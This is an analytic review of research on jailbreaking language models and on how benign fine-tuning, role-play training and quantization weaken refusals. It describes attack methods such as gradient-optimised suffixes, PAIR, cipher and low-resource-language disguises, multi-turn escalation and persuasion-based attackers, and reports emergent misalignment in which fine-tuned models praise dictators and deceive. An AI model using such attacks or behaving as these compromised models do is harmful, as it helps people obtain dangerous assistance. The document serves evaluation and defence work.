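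maximise over s: log p(y | x, s; θ)

Some jailbreak tests use a program to search for a string that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by complying with a harmful request. The search targets the opening because, as Qi and colleagues found, a model that has started to comply often continues. The string may be gibberish to a human reader. The best-known method, GCG, requires the model's weights because it uses gradients, which show how changes to the input would change the probability of a compliant opening. Other programs need only chat access. PAIR, for example, uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each failed attempt.

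An attack developed on one model sometimes works on another. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak robustness, tested attacks from four models on three others. The attack that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time. The review attributes this to similarities in how models continue from certain first words. Someone could therefore optimise a prompt on a downloaded model and use it on a product that runs a different one.

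Disguised-text attacks exploit mismatched generalisation, where a model can understand forms of input that its safety training doesn't cover well. The attacker can put the request in a cipher, write the word that gives it away in ASCII art, present the task as unfinished code, or translate the request into a language that the safety data barely covers. These attacks only work if the model can decode the request, so a more capable model can be more vulnerable until its developer extends refusal training to the disguises it can decode.

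Both explanations apply to prompts filled with long runs of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Models are good at picking up patterns from their input, and this pattern competes with their training to refuse. Safety training data also rarely contains prompts that long.

Gradual escalation begins with harmless questions and moves toward the harmful one in small steps. Each answer makes the next a more natural continuation, an example of competing objectives. *SoK* also cites mismatched generalisation, since most safety datasets consist of short, single-turn exchanges and cover complex dialogue poorly.

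### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure of them, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US reference models.

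The weakness was already known in February 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported on a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. All 50 jailbreak prompts worked on the original DeepSeek R1, compared with 26% on OpenAI's o1-preview.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, were much more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes three tests of the model's safeguards.

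The first test used 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. Many cyber tasks have legitimate uses, so CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent the requests in plain words, then tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without the jailbreak. CAISI also counted the request-relevant keywords in each answer, and the most effective jailbreak tended to lower that count.

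In the second test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks in exploit development, which means turning a software flaw into a working attack. The tasks came from ExploitBench, a benchmark built on real vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model worked as an agent, using tools for up to 300 turns, and CAISI counted the messages it completed before a refusal or a block. GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyber offence when the request is not framed as overtly malicious.

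Defenders also write exploits to show that a flaw is serious, so refusing to write one is harder to justify than refusing a request that states a criminal purpose. But the result is also consistent with mismatched generalisation. A model that has learned to refuse sinister-sounding messages may have seen few examples of refusing a technical task partway through a series of tool calls.

The third test used sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the US models, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI scored the responses for compliance and detail, but not for accuracy.

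The US models had an advantage in all three tests because CAISI ran them with the filters the public gets, including any specialised classifiers their developers had set up. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, with no added filters, as a self-hoster would. This fairly compares what people can obtain, but it can't show how much of the US lead comes from safety fine-tuning. A product builder might close part of the gap by putting a good biology filter around GLM-5.2.

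Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports less favourable evidence on GLM-5.2. In it, Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak for hacking. These discussions are weak evidence of how often jailbreaks succeed. They are also compatible with CAISI's results, since a hacker who describes the task neutrally may get help with little jailbreaking.

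The exploit-development result for GLM-5.2 also held for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In a later joint test by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. Z.ai released a successor to GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, in August 2026, according to NIST.

### Whether open weights make a model weaker against prompts

DeepSeek R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 are both open-weight models from Chinese companies, but in CAISI's two evaluations, DeepSeek R1-0528 answered nearly every malicious request under a jailbreak, while GLM-5.2 refused most of them. This is evidence against the strongest version of a common belief, reflected in the CBS News headline *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, that publishing a model's weights itself makes the model easier to jailbreak. A model computes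 the same probabilities whether or not its weights are public, so its response to a given prompt depends on its training.

The two evaluations used different requests and jailbreaks, so they can't measure how much open-weight models improved in the ten months between them. Testing models on the same set of attacks is more useful for ranking them. *aiXamine* (2026) scored open and closed models on three groups of jailbreaks, with 100 as the best possible score.

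| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 99.24 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Open | 98.57 |
| Claude-4.5 | Closed | 98.46 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Open | 91.92 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 90.21 |
| Grok 4.1 | Closed | 78.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 51.79 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 51.35 |

Open models appear at both ends of the table. The largest differences came from PAIR, the attack that rewrites its prompt after each failure. GPT-5 scored 75 against it and Grok 4.1 scored 38, while Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough for a laptop, scored 97. However, these attacks are well known and developers can train against them, so even a score of 99 is little evidence that a model would resist an attack that was unpublished when it was trained.

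Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much newer model than R1, refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Yet three jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. Two of them required control of the system prompt, and one of those also required control of the first words of the reply, neither of which a chat user normally has. But the most successful needed only an ordinary message. Someone had posted it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro.

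Publishing the weights does help attackers in other ways. For example, they can compute gradients and use them to optimise attack text automatically. People who host a model themselves can also remove its refusals altogether, so CAISI notes that its prompt tests give a lower bound on how easily people can misuse a model.

### Attacks over several turns

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study from the network equipment company Cisco, compared single messages with conversations on eight open-weight models. The single-turn test used 1,024 prompts per model. In the multi-turn test, another model pursued 96 harmful aims in conversations averaging five to ten turns. It used five strategies, including role-play, gradual escalation and splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, and adjusted its messages to the replies.

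| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% |

Chang and colleagues describe the multi-turn success rates as 2 to 10 times the single-turn rates, but their own figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5. The increase is still large for every model except Gemma. Success rates varied much less by strategy than by model. Across the five strategies, Mistral's ranged from 89% to 95% and Gemma's from 20% to 33%.

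The study attributes the differences to developers' priorities, and Gemma's result to Google's emphasis on safety. Size may also be a reason. This Gemma has only a billion weights, far fewer than Mistral Large-2 or Llama 3.3, and a model that small may fail to follow a long manipulation or to produce anything harmful enough to count. Single-turn attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Phi-4 or GPT-OSS-20b, which suggests its refusals are not unusually strong.

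The study also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by 2025, both to write the attacks and to judge whether they worked. It reports 499 conversations across all models, but testing 96 aims with five strategies each would take 480 for a single model, so the sample behind each percentage is unclear. Cisco sells products that protect against such attacks. These problems do not make the jump from 13% to 86% for Qwen3-32B likely to be spurious, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

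Closed models show the same weakness to very different degrees. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 of them for Cisco, without any product's filters, and found multi-turn attack success rates from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Turning on that Grok model's reasoning mode cut its rate to 43.47%. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.74% on single prompts to 24.68% over several turns. Multi-turn attacks weren't always more successful, though. Amazon's three Nova models all had lower rates over several turns than on single prompts, and Nova Lite's fell from about 64% to 29%.

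Most of the 15 closed models stayed below 31%, but this does not show that closed models are generally safer, because the two Cisco studies count successes differently. The 2025 study counted whether a conversation reached its harmful aim, while the 2026 study counted individual attacks, with about five to a conversation. If one attack in five succeeds, the first method counts the conversation as a success and the second records 20%.

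Multi-turn attacks also often succeed against other open-weight models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused all 50 direct requests for harmful behaviours. When a simulated conversation came before the request, the model gave harmful answers for 90% of the behaviours, or 72% under a stricter standard of severity. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-8B were 100% and 94%. The larger gpt-oss model was more robust than the smaller one on average, but neither resisted this attack well.

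*ICON* (2026) reports that one multi-turn attack method succeeded almost equally often against open and closed models, with rates of 96.5% for Meta's Llama-4, 96.5% for GPT-5.1 and 97.0% for Claude-4.5. Conley and Chang report rates between 11% and 14% for three Claude 4.5 models. A gap this wide must come largely from differences in the attacks and the scoring, which is a good reason not to treat any single attack success rate as a property of a model.

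In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacker model to choose among 40 persuasion techniques from social psychology and switch techniques based on the target model's replies, over at most five turns. The attacker succeeded in 87.3% of cases on average against four open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and Mistral, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

TROJail, an earlier multi-turn attack with no list of persuasion techniques, reached 86.2% in the same tests, while the best single-turn method reached 63.6%. Most of PsychJail's advantage over single messages therefore seems to come from having several turns and training the attacker to use them. The persuasion techniques add about one point on average. Feng and colleagues stress gains of 4.2 points on one benchmark for the Llama and Gemma models, but that benchmark had only 55 requests, so a gain of that size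 amounts to about two requests.

Different persuasion techniques worked on different models. Feng and colleagues conjecture that models have "psychological profiles", with one vulnerable mainly to rational argument and another to appeals to credibility, but the pattern may simply reflect differences in training data. A product builder who tests only one style of persuasion can therefore miss the style that works on their model.

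### How testers judge success

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so most researchers use software to judge them. The simplest method searches each answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the answer as a successful jailbreak if it contains none. Other methods use a language model to classify each answer as harmful or not, given the request and the answer.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, compared such judges with people. They ran five jailbreak methods on four older models, using 200 harmful requests, and five graduate students rated the answers by majority vote. An answer counted as successful only if it gave detailed, accurate and usable guidance for the original request. Averaging the study's results over all 20 combinations of model and method gives these success rates:

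| Judge | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 70% |
| Llama Guard | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 39% |
| HarmBench classifier | 36% |
| StrongREJECT | 21% |
| Human raters | 11% |

Searching for refusal phrases overstates success the most, because a useless answer may contain none of them. Liu and colleagues attribute the errors of the other automatic judges in the table to giving too much weight to harmful content, which an answer can contain without helping with the request. In one example, an automatic judge counted it as a success when the model responded to a request about physical assault by writing about attacks on the internet. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for policy violations, errs in the other direction, flagging only about 2% of the answers on average.

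The error varies with the attack. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and wraps it in another task, had a 77% success rate against GPT-4o-mini when GPT-4 judged the answers and 22.5% when people did. ReNeLLM has the highest average success rate in *SoK* and is the best single-turn method in PsychJail's comparison. Some of its lead may therefore come from answers that automated judges count as harmful but people don't.

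Feng and colleagues scored PsychJail with the HarmBench classifier, whose scores were about 25 points higher than human ratings in Liu's study. Subtracting 25 from 87.3% would be wrong, because the two studies used different attacks and models, and Feng's group counted an answer as harmful only when the classifier's score passed 0.9. But the same classifier also supplied the reward during the attacker's training, which teaches an attacker to produce whatever the classifier counts as harmful, including answers it wrongly labels harmful. A judge not used in training, or a few hundred human ratings, would have been a better test.

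### Why a jailbroken answer can be less useful

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type. Outright refusals were common for PAIR, whose prompts keep the harmful intent fairly visible. Heavier disguises led to fewer refusals but more answers that were irrelevant or too vague to use. A disguise gives the model extra material to deal with, such as a story or a decoding task, which leaves less of the answer for the request itself. Rewriting can also change the request, as when one method turned a question about stealing sensitive information into one about ordinary theft.

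This may explain why public jailbreaks lowered the detail in GLM-5.2's answers. Alternatively, the model may have learned to recognise some of those jailbreaks and responded more cautiously to them.

Jailbreaks don't always make a model less capable. Struppek and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. They attacked it by claiming special permission or faking a safety check, and left the question itself in plain words. This kind of attack doesn't make the request harder for the model to understand, so when it works, the attacker can still use most of the model's ability.

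### Repeated tries

A model that resists a jailbreak 95% of the time may sound fairly safe, but a chat user can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each jailbreak attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Even at 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%.

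Tries are often not independent, and then the formula can be far off. Suppose a jailbreak always works on 5% of harmful requests and never on the rest. The average success rate is 5%, but someone who repeats one randomly chosen request 20 times still has only a 5% chance of an answer. In a milder case, half the requests have a 10% chance per try and the other half have none. Twenty tries then succeed for 44% of requests, while the formula gives 64%. Whenever requests differ in difficulty, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the chance that repeated tries succeed.

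A model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same message can be refused once and answered the next time. If the builder sets the software to always pick the most likely token, repeating a message will usually produce the same reply, and the attacker has to change the wording to get a different one.

An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because p rises from one try to the next. PAIR and the multi-turn attackers are designed to do this. Within one conversation, though, a refusal stays in the model's input and can make another refusal more likely. Starting a new conversation avoids that problem.

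Multi-turn attacks may succeed more often than single-turn attacks partly because they give the attacker more tries. In Cisco's 2025 study, the average success rate was 13.1% for single-turn attacks and 64.2% for multi-turn attacks. Seven independent tries at the single-turn rate would produce at least one success 63% of the time, close to the multi-turn average. The same calculation is less accurate for individual models. It predicts 61% for Qwen3-32B, which reached 86%, and 69% for Gemma-3-1B, which reached only 26%. For Qwen3-32B, the conversation itself seems to have weakened refusals beyond what extra tries would explain.

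Published scores treat repeated attempts differently. CAISI chose the one jailbreak that worked best on each model overall, so its figure for GLM-5.2 is not the success rate of someone who tries all 30 jailbreaks on every request. *MultiBreak* (2026), a set of multi-turn attacks, reports "ASR@10", which usually means at least one success in ten tries. This rate was above 88% for every model tested when one automatic judge scored the responses, and above 78% with another.

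Judging errors build up over repeated tries too. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 3% of harmless answers as successful jailbreaks. After 20 independent tries per request, it would report at least one jailbreak for about 46% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

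## Experiments on what a product builder's own fine-tuning does to refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. They suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that its training to be helpful might conflict with its training to refuse.

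Later work confirmed the effect but found that it depends heavily on the data. According to a review by Cao and colleagues, researchers have traced the damage to training examples that resemble harmful ones, statistical outliers, the new data's similarity to the developer's safety data, and the style of the data. Style is the easiest of these for a product builder to check, and Cao's group tested its effect on a large scale in November 2026.

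### 138 harmless fine-tunes

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral, Gemma and OLMo families, on five harmless datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca are instruction-style datasets, which pair varied requests with helpful answers. GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions) are task-style datasets, which train a model on one kind of problem.

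Most of the runs used LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a cheap and popular way to fine-tune. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

A and B are thin matrices, r is their rank, and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. At the rank of 16 used here, LoRA adjusts 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

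Each LoRA run used 1,600 training examples. The researchers trained every combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, which set chance details of the training such as the order of the examples, for a total of 120 runs. They also fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the three instruction-style datasets, which added 18 runs.

Each resulting model responded to 288 plainly worded harmful requests, and a language model judged whether each response made a substantive attempt to help. A run counted as having weakened refusal if the compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points. 84 of the 138 runs met this threshold.

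| Model | Compliance before | Runs that weakened refusal | Compliance in those runs | Compliance in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18.1–23.6% | 1.7–15.3% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 11.8–47.6% | 0.3–8.3% |
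| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13.2–35.8% | 0.7–11.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 0.7% | 9 of 9 | 53.5–84.4% | none |
| Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning | 3.1% | 9 of 9 | 40.6–70.8% | none |

The style of the data mattered most. Excluding Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a different architecture, fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs, on Dolly in 18 of 21, and on Code-Alpaca in 15 of 21, with median rises in compliance of 22, 22 and 15 points respectively. Task-style data usually changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was GSM8K on OLMo-2-13B, which raised it by 23 to 35 points.

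Refusals also weakened early in training. Among the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, the researchers tracked one seed for each combination of model and dataset. After 200 training examples, compliance had risen by a median of 9 points, out of an eventual 22.

The random seed also made a large difference. Three fine-tuning runs of Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca, identical except for the seed, ended with compliance rates of 34%, 47% and 59%. Across all combinations of model and dataset, the median gap between the highest and lowest seeds was 5 percentage points, and the largest was 26.

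No human checked the judge's labels, but a second judge from another model family agreed on 98.7% of the answers from the LoRA runs on the main seven models. Agreement was 93.3% after full fine-tuning, so the rates for full fine-tuning are less certain. The large gap between instruction-style and task-style data appeared under both judges.

### The model still recognises harmful requests

A model that has stopped refusing may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may distinguish them and answer anyway. Compliance rates look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, Cao and colleagues trained probes on each original model. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, here to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to every fine-tuned version and measured how far apart the two groups of scores were:

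d′ = (m_harmful − m_harmless) / s

The two m's are the probe's average scores for harmful and harmless requests, and s is the typical spread of scores within each group. Dividing a fine-tuned model's d′ by the original model's gives the fraction of the separation that remains after fine-tuning.

At the last token of the user's request, that share was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including a Ministral model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The share changed a few tokens later, at the last marker before the answer, where the model computes the first word of its reply. Its median there was 0.38 in the runs that weakened refusal and 0.87 in the others.

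One example is a request for instructions on robbing a bank. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the request's score at the last marker was 1.02 before fine-tuning, 0.52 after Alpaca training and 1.01 after GSM8K training. The Alpaca version answered the request, and the GSM8K version refused.

These results are evidence against forgetting as the main cause of lost refusals. They do not establish that the change at the last marker causes the loss, because a probe shows only what information the activations contain, and fine-tuning also disturbed unrelated information at that marker. The probes performed worse on requests from unfamiliar sources, where the median share that survived at the end of the request was 0.84 in models with weakened refusal.

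Because the signal survives, a monitor that reads the model's activations at the end of the request might keep working after a product builder fine-tunes the model. The surviving signal may also help explain why Chhabra and colleagues could restore refusals in fine-tuned models without retraining the models.

### Damage that plain requests do not reveal

Cao's group tested only plain requests, which can miss part of the damage. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 models on four harmless datasets, then tested each with 5,000 plain harmful questions and 5,000 that included a jailbreak. After training on Python code, Llama-3 gave unsafe answers to 4.3% of the plain questions, compared with 4.4% before, but its rate on the jailbreak questions doubled from 36.7% to 73.4%.

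The medical derivative of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Chhabra and colleagues repaired had the same hidden weakness. Before the repair, it answered none of 100 plain harmful requests but was vulnerable to an automated jailbreak. Task-style training may therefore be less safe than results on plain requests suggest.

Li and colleagues also found that the layout of the training answers affects how often a model replies unsafely. They had another model rewrite the answers as structured lists without changing their meaning. Llama-3 trained on the original medical answers gave unsafe replies to 15.3% of plain questions and 95.8% of jailbreak questions. With the rewritten answers, the figures were 4.5% and 70.3%. The rewriting reduced unsafe replies in most of their tests, though after code training it slightly raised Qwen2's rate on plain questions. Li and colleagues suspect that models keep their safety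 training better when new answers have a format the models already tend to use. A builder could try this cheaply, but the 70.3% jailbreak rate is still nearly double Llama-3's rate before the medical training.

### Role-play data and companion products

Builders of companion apps often fine-tune a model to stay in character. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each to play a different character. On 520 harmful requests, the average refusal rate fell from 98.5% to 74.8%. One copy adopted the playful tone of Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, while going along with a harmful request.

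For ten of the characters, they repeated the training on two other models. The table gives average refusal rates before and after full fine-tuning.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% → 73.0% | 78.8% → 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% → 81.3% | 45.6% → 47.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% → 91.4% | 30.4% → 35.9% |

All three models refused fewer plain requests, but only Llama-3 became weaker against jailbreaks. Refusals also fell further the more villainous the character was. Someone who looks only at an app's average over its whole cast could therefore miss a few characters that are much less safe than the rest.

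However, role-play data may be no worse than other conversational data. The 95 role-play copies lost 24 points of refusal on average, while the Alpaca runs on the newer Llama-3.1-8B raised compliance by 34 to 58 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differed in their training, requests and scoring. The scoring probably makes the role-play figure look worse, because Cao's judge counted an answer that dodged the request as safe, whereas an evasive joke told in character may count as a lost refusal in the role-play experiment.

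Li and colleagues measured the effect of role-play separately from that of statements such as "as an AI", which refer to the model's identity. Their dataset on Singapore's culture contained thousands of these statements. In a version with plainly formatted answers, they removed the statements and then added an instruction to act as a Singapore tourist guide. The table gives the rate of unsafe answers to plain harmful questions after each kind of training.

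| Training data | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With identity statements | 3.1% | 24.0% | 4.3% |
| With identity statements and role-play | 4.5% | 26.0% | 4.3% |
| Without identity statements | 39.3% | 38.0% | 5.8% |
| Role-play without identity statements | 64.2% | 32.8% | 6.4% |

For Llama-3, the identity statements prevented most of the damage, and role-play did serious harm only without them. Qwen2 barely changed. Role-play had the opposite effect on Mistral when the training data lacked identity statements, lowering its rate of unsafe answers from 38.0% to 32.8%. On the medical data, asking Qwen2 to act as a medical professional also lowered its rate, from 13.4% to 11.1%. Reversals of this size could be chance, given how much the results varied with the random seed in Cao's experiments, but the changes in Llama-3 are too large to dismiss as easily.

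A tourist guide is a much milder role than most companion characters, but the result suggests a conflict for companion apps. A character is less convincing if it keeps saying that it is a language model, so a builder might delete those sentences from the training data. Deleting them may also remove what protects the model's refusals.

### Emergent misalignment

Some fine-tuning changes more than refusals. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow, harmful data starts giving harmful answers to ordinary questions about unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model trained on 6,000 such examples begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Most of the effect disappears when the same code is presented as material for a security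 course, so what the model learns depends on the apparent purpose of the bad answers as well as their content.

One explanation is that the training strengthens an unpleasant character the model had already learned to imitate. As evidence, the same paper identified a small set of directions in the activations shared by four unrelated kinds of bad data. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so widely.

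Training on insecure code reliably produces the effect in only a few open-weight models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 such models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large models, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three others did so with one seed. Character.AI uses a version of Qwen3-235B.

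The misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. Training on reckless medical advice was much worse. It made all 12 models misaligned, and stopping early never avoided this without losing more than 10% of what the model had learned. Some of the measured misalignment may be the trained behavior itself, since many of the test questions also concerned harm and safety.

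Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, dealt with that problem by leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training data. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and dangerous advice. For each kind they calculated:

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

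Here r is the rate of the behavior, so Δ is the share of the possible increase that occurred. If deception rises from 20% to 60% of answers, Δ is 0.5. The average Δ was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost general ability, which may explain part of its score. Qwen3.8 may not be immune despite its near-zero result, because LoRA adapts less of that model's unusual architecture. Each combination used only one seed.

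The newer study found no clear link between model size and susceptibility, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. But their correlation came mainly from models with more than 200 billion weights, and the largest model in the newer study has 70 billion.

A product builder who fine-tunes on accurate, harmless data probably faces little risk of emergent misalignment. When Domingues and colleagues trained on the same prompts with good answers, the average shift was close to zero. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

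In contrast, *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers to about 6% of test questions after training on aesthetic preferences and 5% after training on toilet humor, counting only coherent answers. Such low rates deserve caution because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect is sensitive to minor features of the data. In one of its experiments, a model seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

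The risk is more serious for a builder who trains on unchecked medical or financial advice. Spreading the errors across more subjects may not reduce it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found more misalignment when the same amount of bad data covered more subjects.

In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, some models behaved much worse, even though each model's average refusal rate changed by between −6 and +4 points. A refusal test could easily miss this problem, so the builder also has to ask harmless questions and read the answers.

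Even harmless fine-tuning can make a companion app's character less consistent, whether or not it affects refusals. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked four models to answer a questionnaire about morality as each of 100 personas, ten times per question. Their measure of how consistently a persona answered fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code. It also fell by 60% after training on secure code, though those answers usually moved by only one point on a six-point scale.

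### Compressing the model for cheaper serving

After fine-tuning, a builder may compress the model to save memory and computing costs. Quantization, the usual method, stores each weight at lower precision. Four-bit quantization rounds each weight to one of 16 values, so the file is about a quarter the size of the usual 16-bit version. The most common form of quantization involves no further training, but the rounding changes nearly every weight a little.

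*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) audited 51 combinations of model and compression format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by at least 12 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. In the worst case, a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while the main quality score rose by 8, so a builder who checked only text quality would have approved the model.

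Milder compression did much less damage. According to the audit's main judge, refusal rates changed by less than 3 points in versions with about 5 to 8 bits per weight in GGUF, a format common on personal computers.

Refusals can also increase. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 4-bit versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion weights against the originals. The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, 34.8% compared with 45.0%, but it had not become better at recognising harm, since it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. When given the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content more often than the original, by 6 points according to an automatic judge and 19 according to human labels. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed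 no significant change in either test.

To find out why the results differed, Kaya isolated the rounding error E and added different amounts of it to the original weights W:

W_a = W + aE

Setting a to 1 reproduces the 4-bit model's rounding error, and setting it to −1 reverses that error. As a increased, Qwen2.5-3B became steadily more compliant, while Llama-3.2-3B became steadily less compliant. Random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero. The effect on compliance therefore depends on the particular rounding error and cannot be predicted from the number of bits.

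The name of a quantization method does not reliably predict how it will affect refusals. In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal rate of an AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B fell by 23 points, while Kaya's AWQ version of the same model showed no significant change on jailbreak prompts. The tests used different requests, and the two versions were quantized separately, with different rounding errors.

Kaya found no significant change in any 8-bit version after correcting for the number of tests, so 8 bits looks like the safer choice where memory allows. Quantization-aware training trains the model further while simulating the rounding. According to the review in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), this tends to weaken safety, while results for compression without training are mixed. The same review cites evidence that larger models behave more consistently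 across compression methods, but Kadadekar and Kaya tested only small models, and neither fine-tuned a model on a builder's data before compressing it.

### What averages can tell a builder about one model

Across Cao's seven main models, 54 of 63 LoRA runs on instruction-style data weakened refusal, compared with 3 of 42 on task-style data. A builder who plans to train on varied requests and helpful answers should therefore expect to lose some refusals. But none of the five datasets contained customer-service conversations or companion chats, so builders with such data have to guess which group it resembles.

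Averages are much less useful for predicting one model's compliance rate. The median rise of 22 points for Alpaca covers models that started with compliance rates from 0.7% to 24.3%, and even on Llama-3.1-8B alone the three seeds ended 25 points apart. Testing the finished model is far more precise. If it answers 25% of 288 harmful requests, the standard error is:

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 288) = 0.026

The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, or 5 percentage points either way. If the model refuses all 288 requests, it probably complies with less than about 1% of requests of the same kind. Neither calculation covers other kinds of requests, jailbreaks or errors by the judge.

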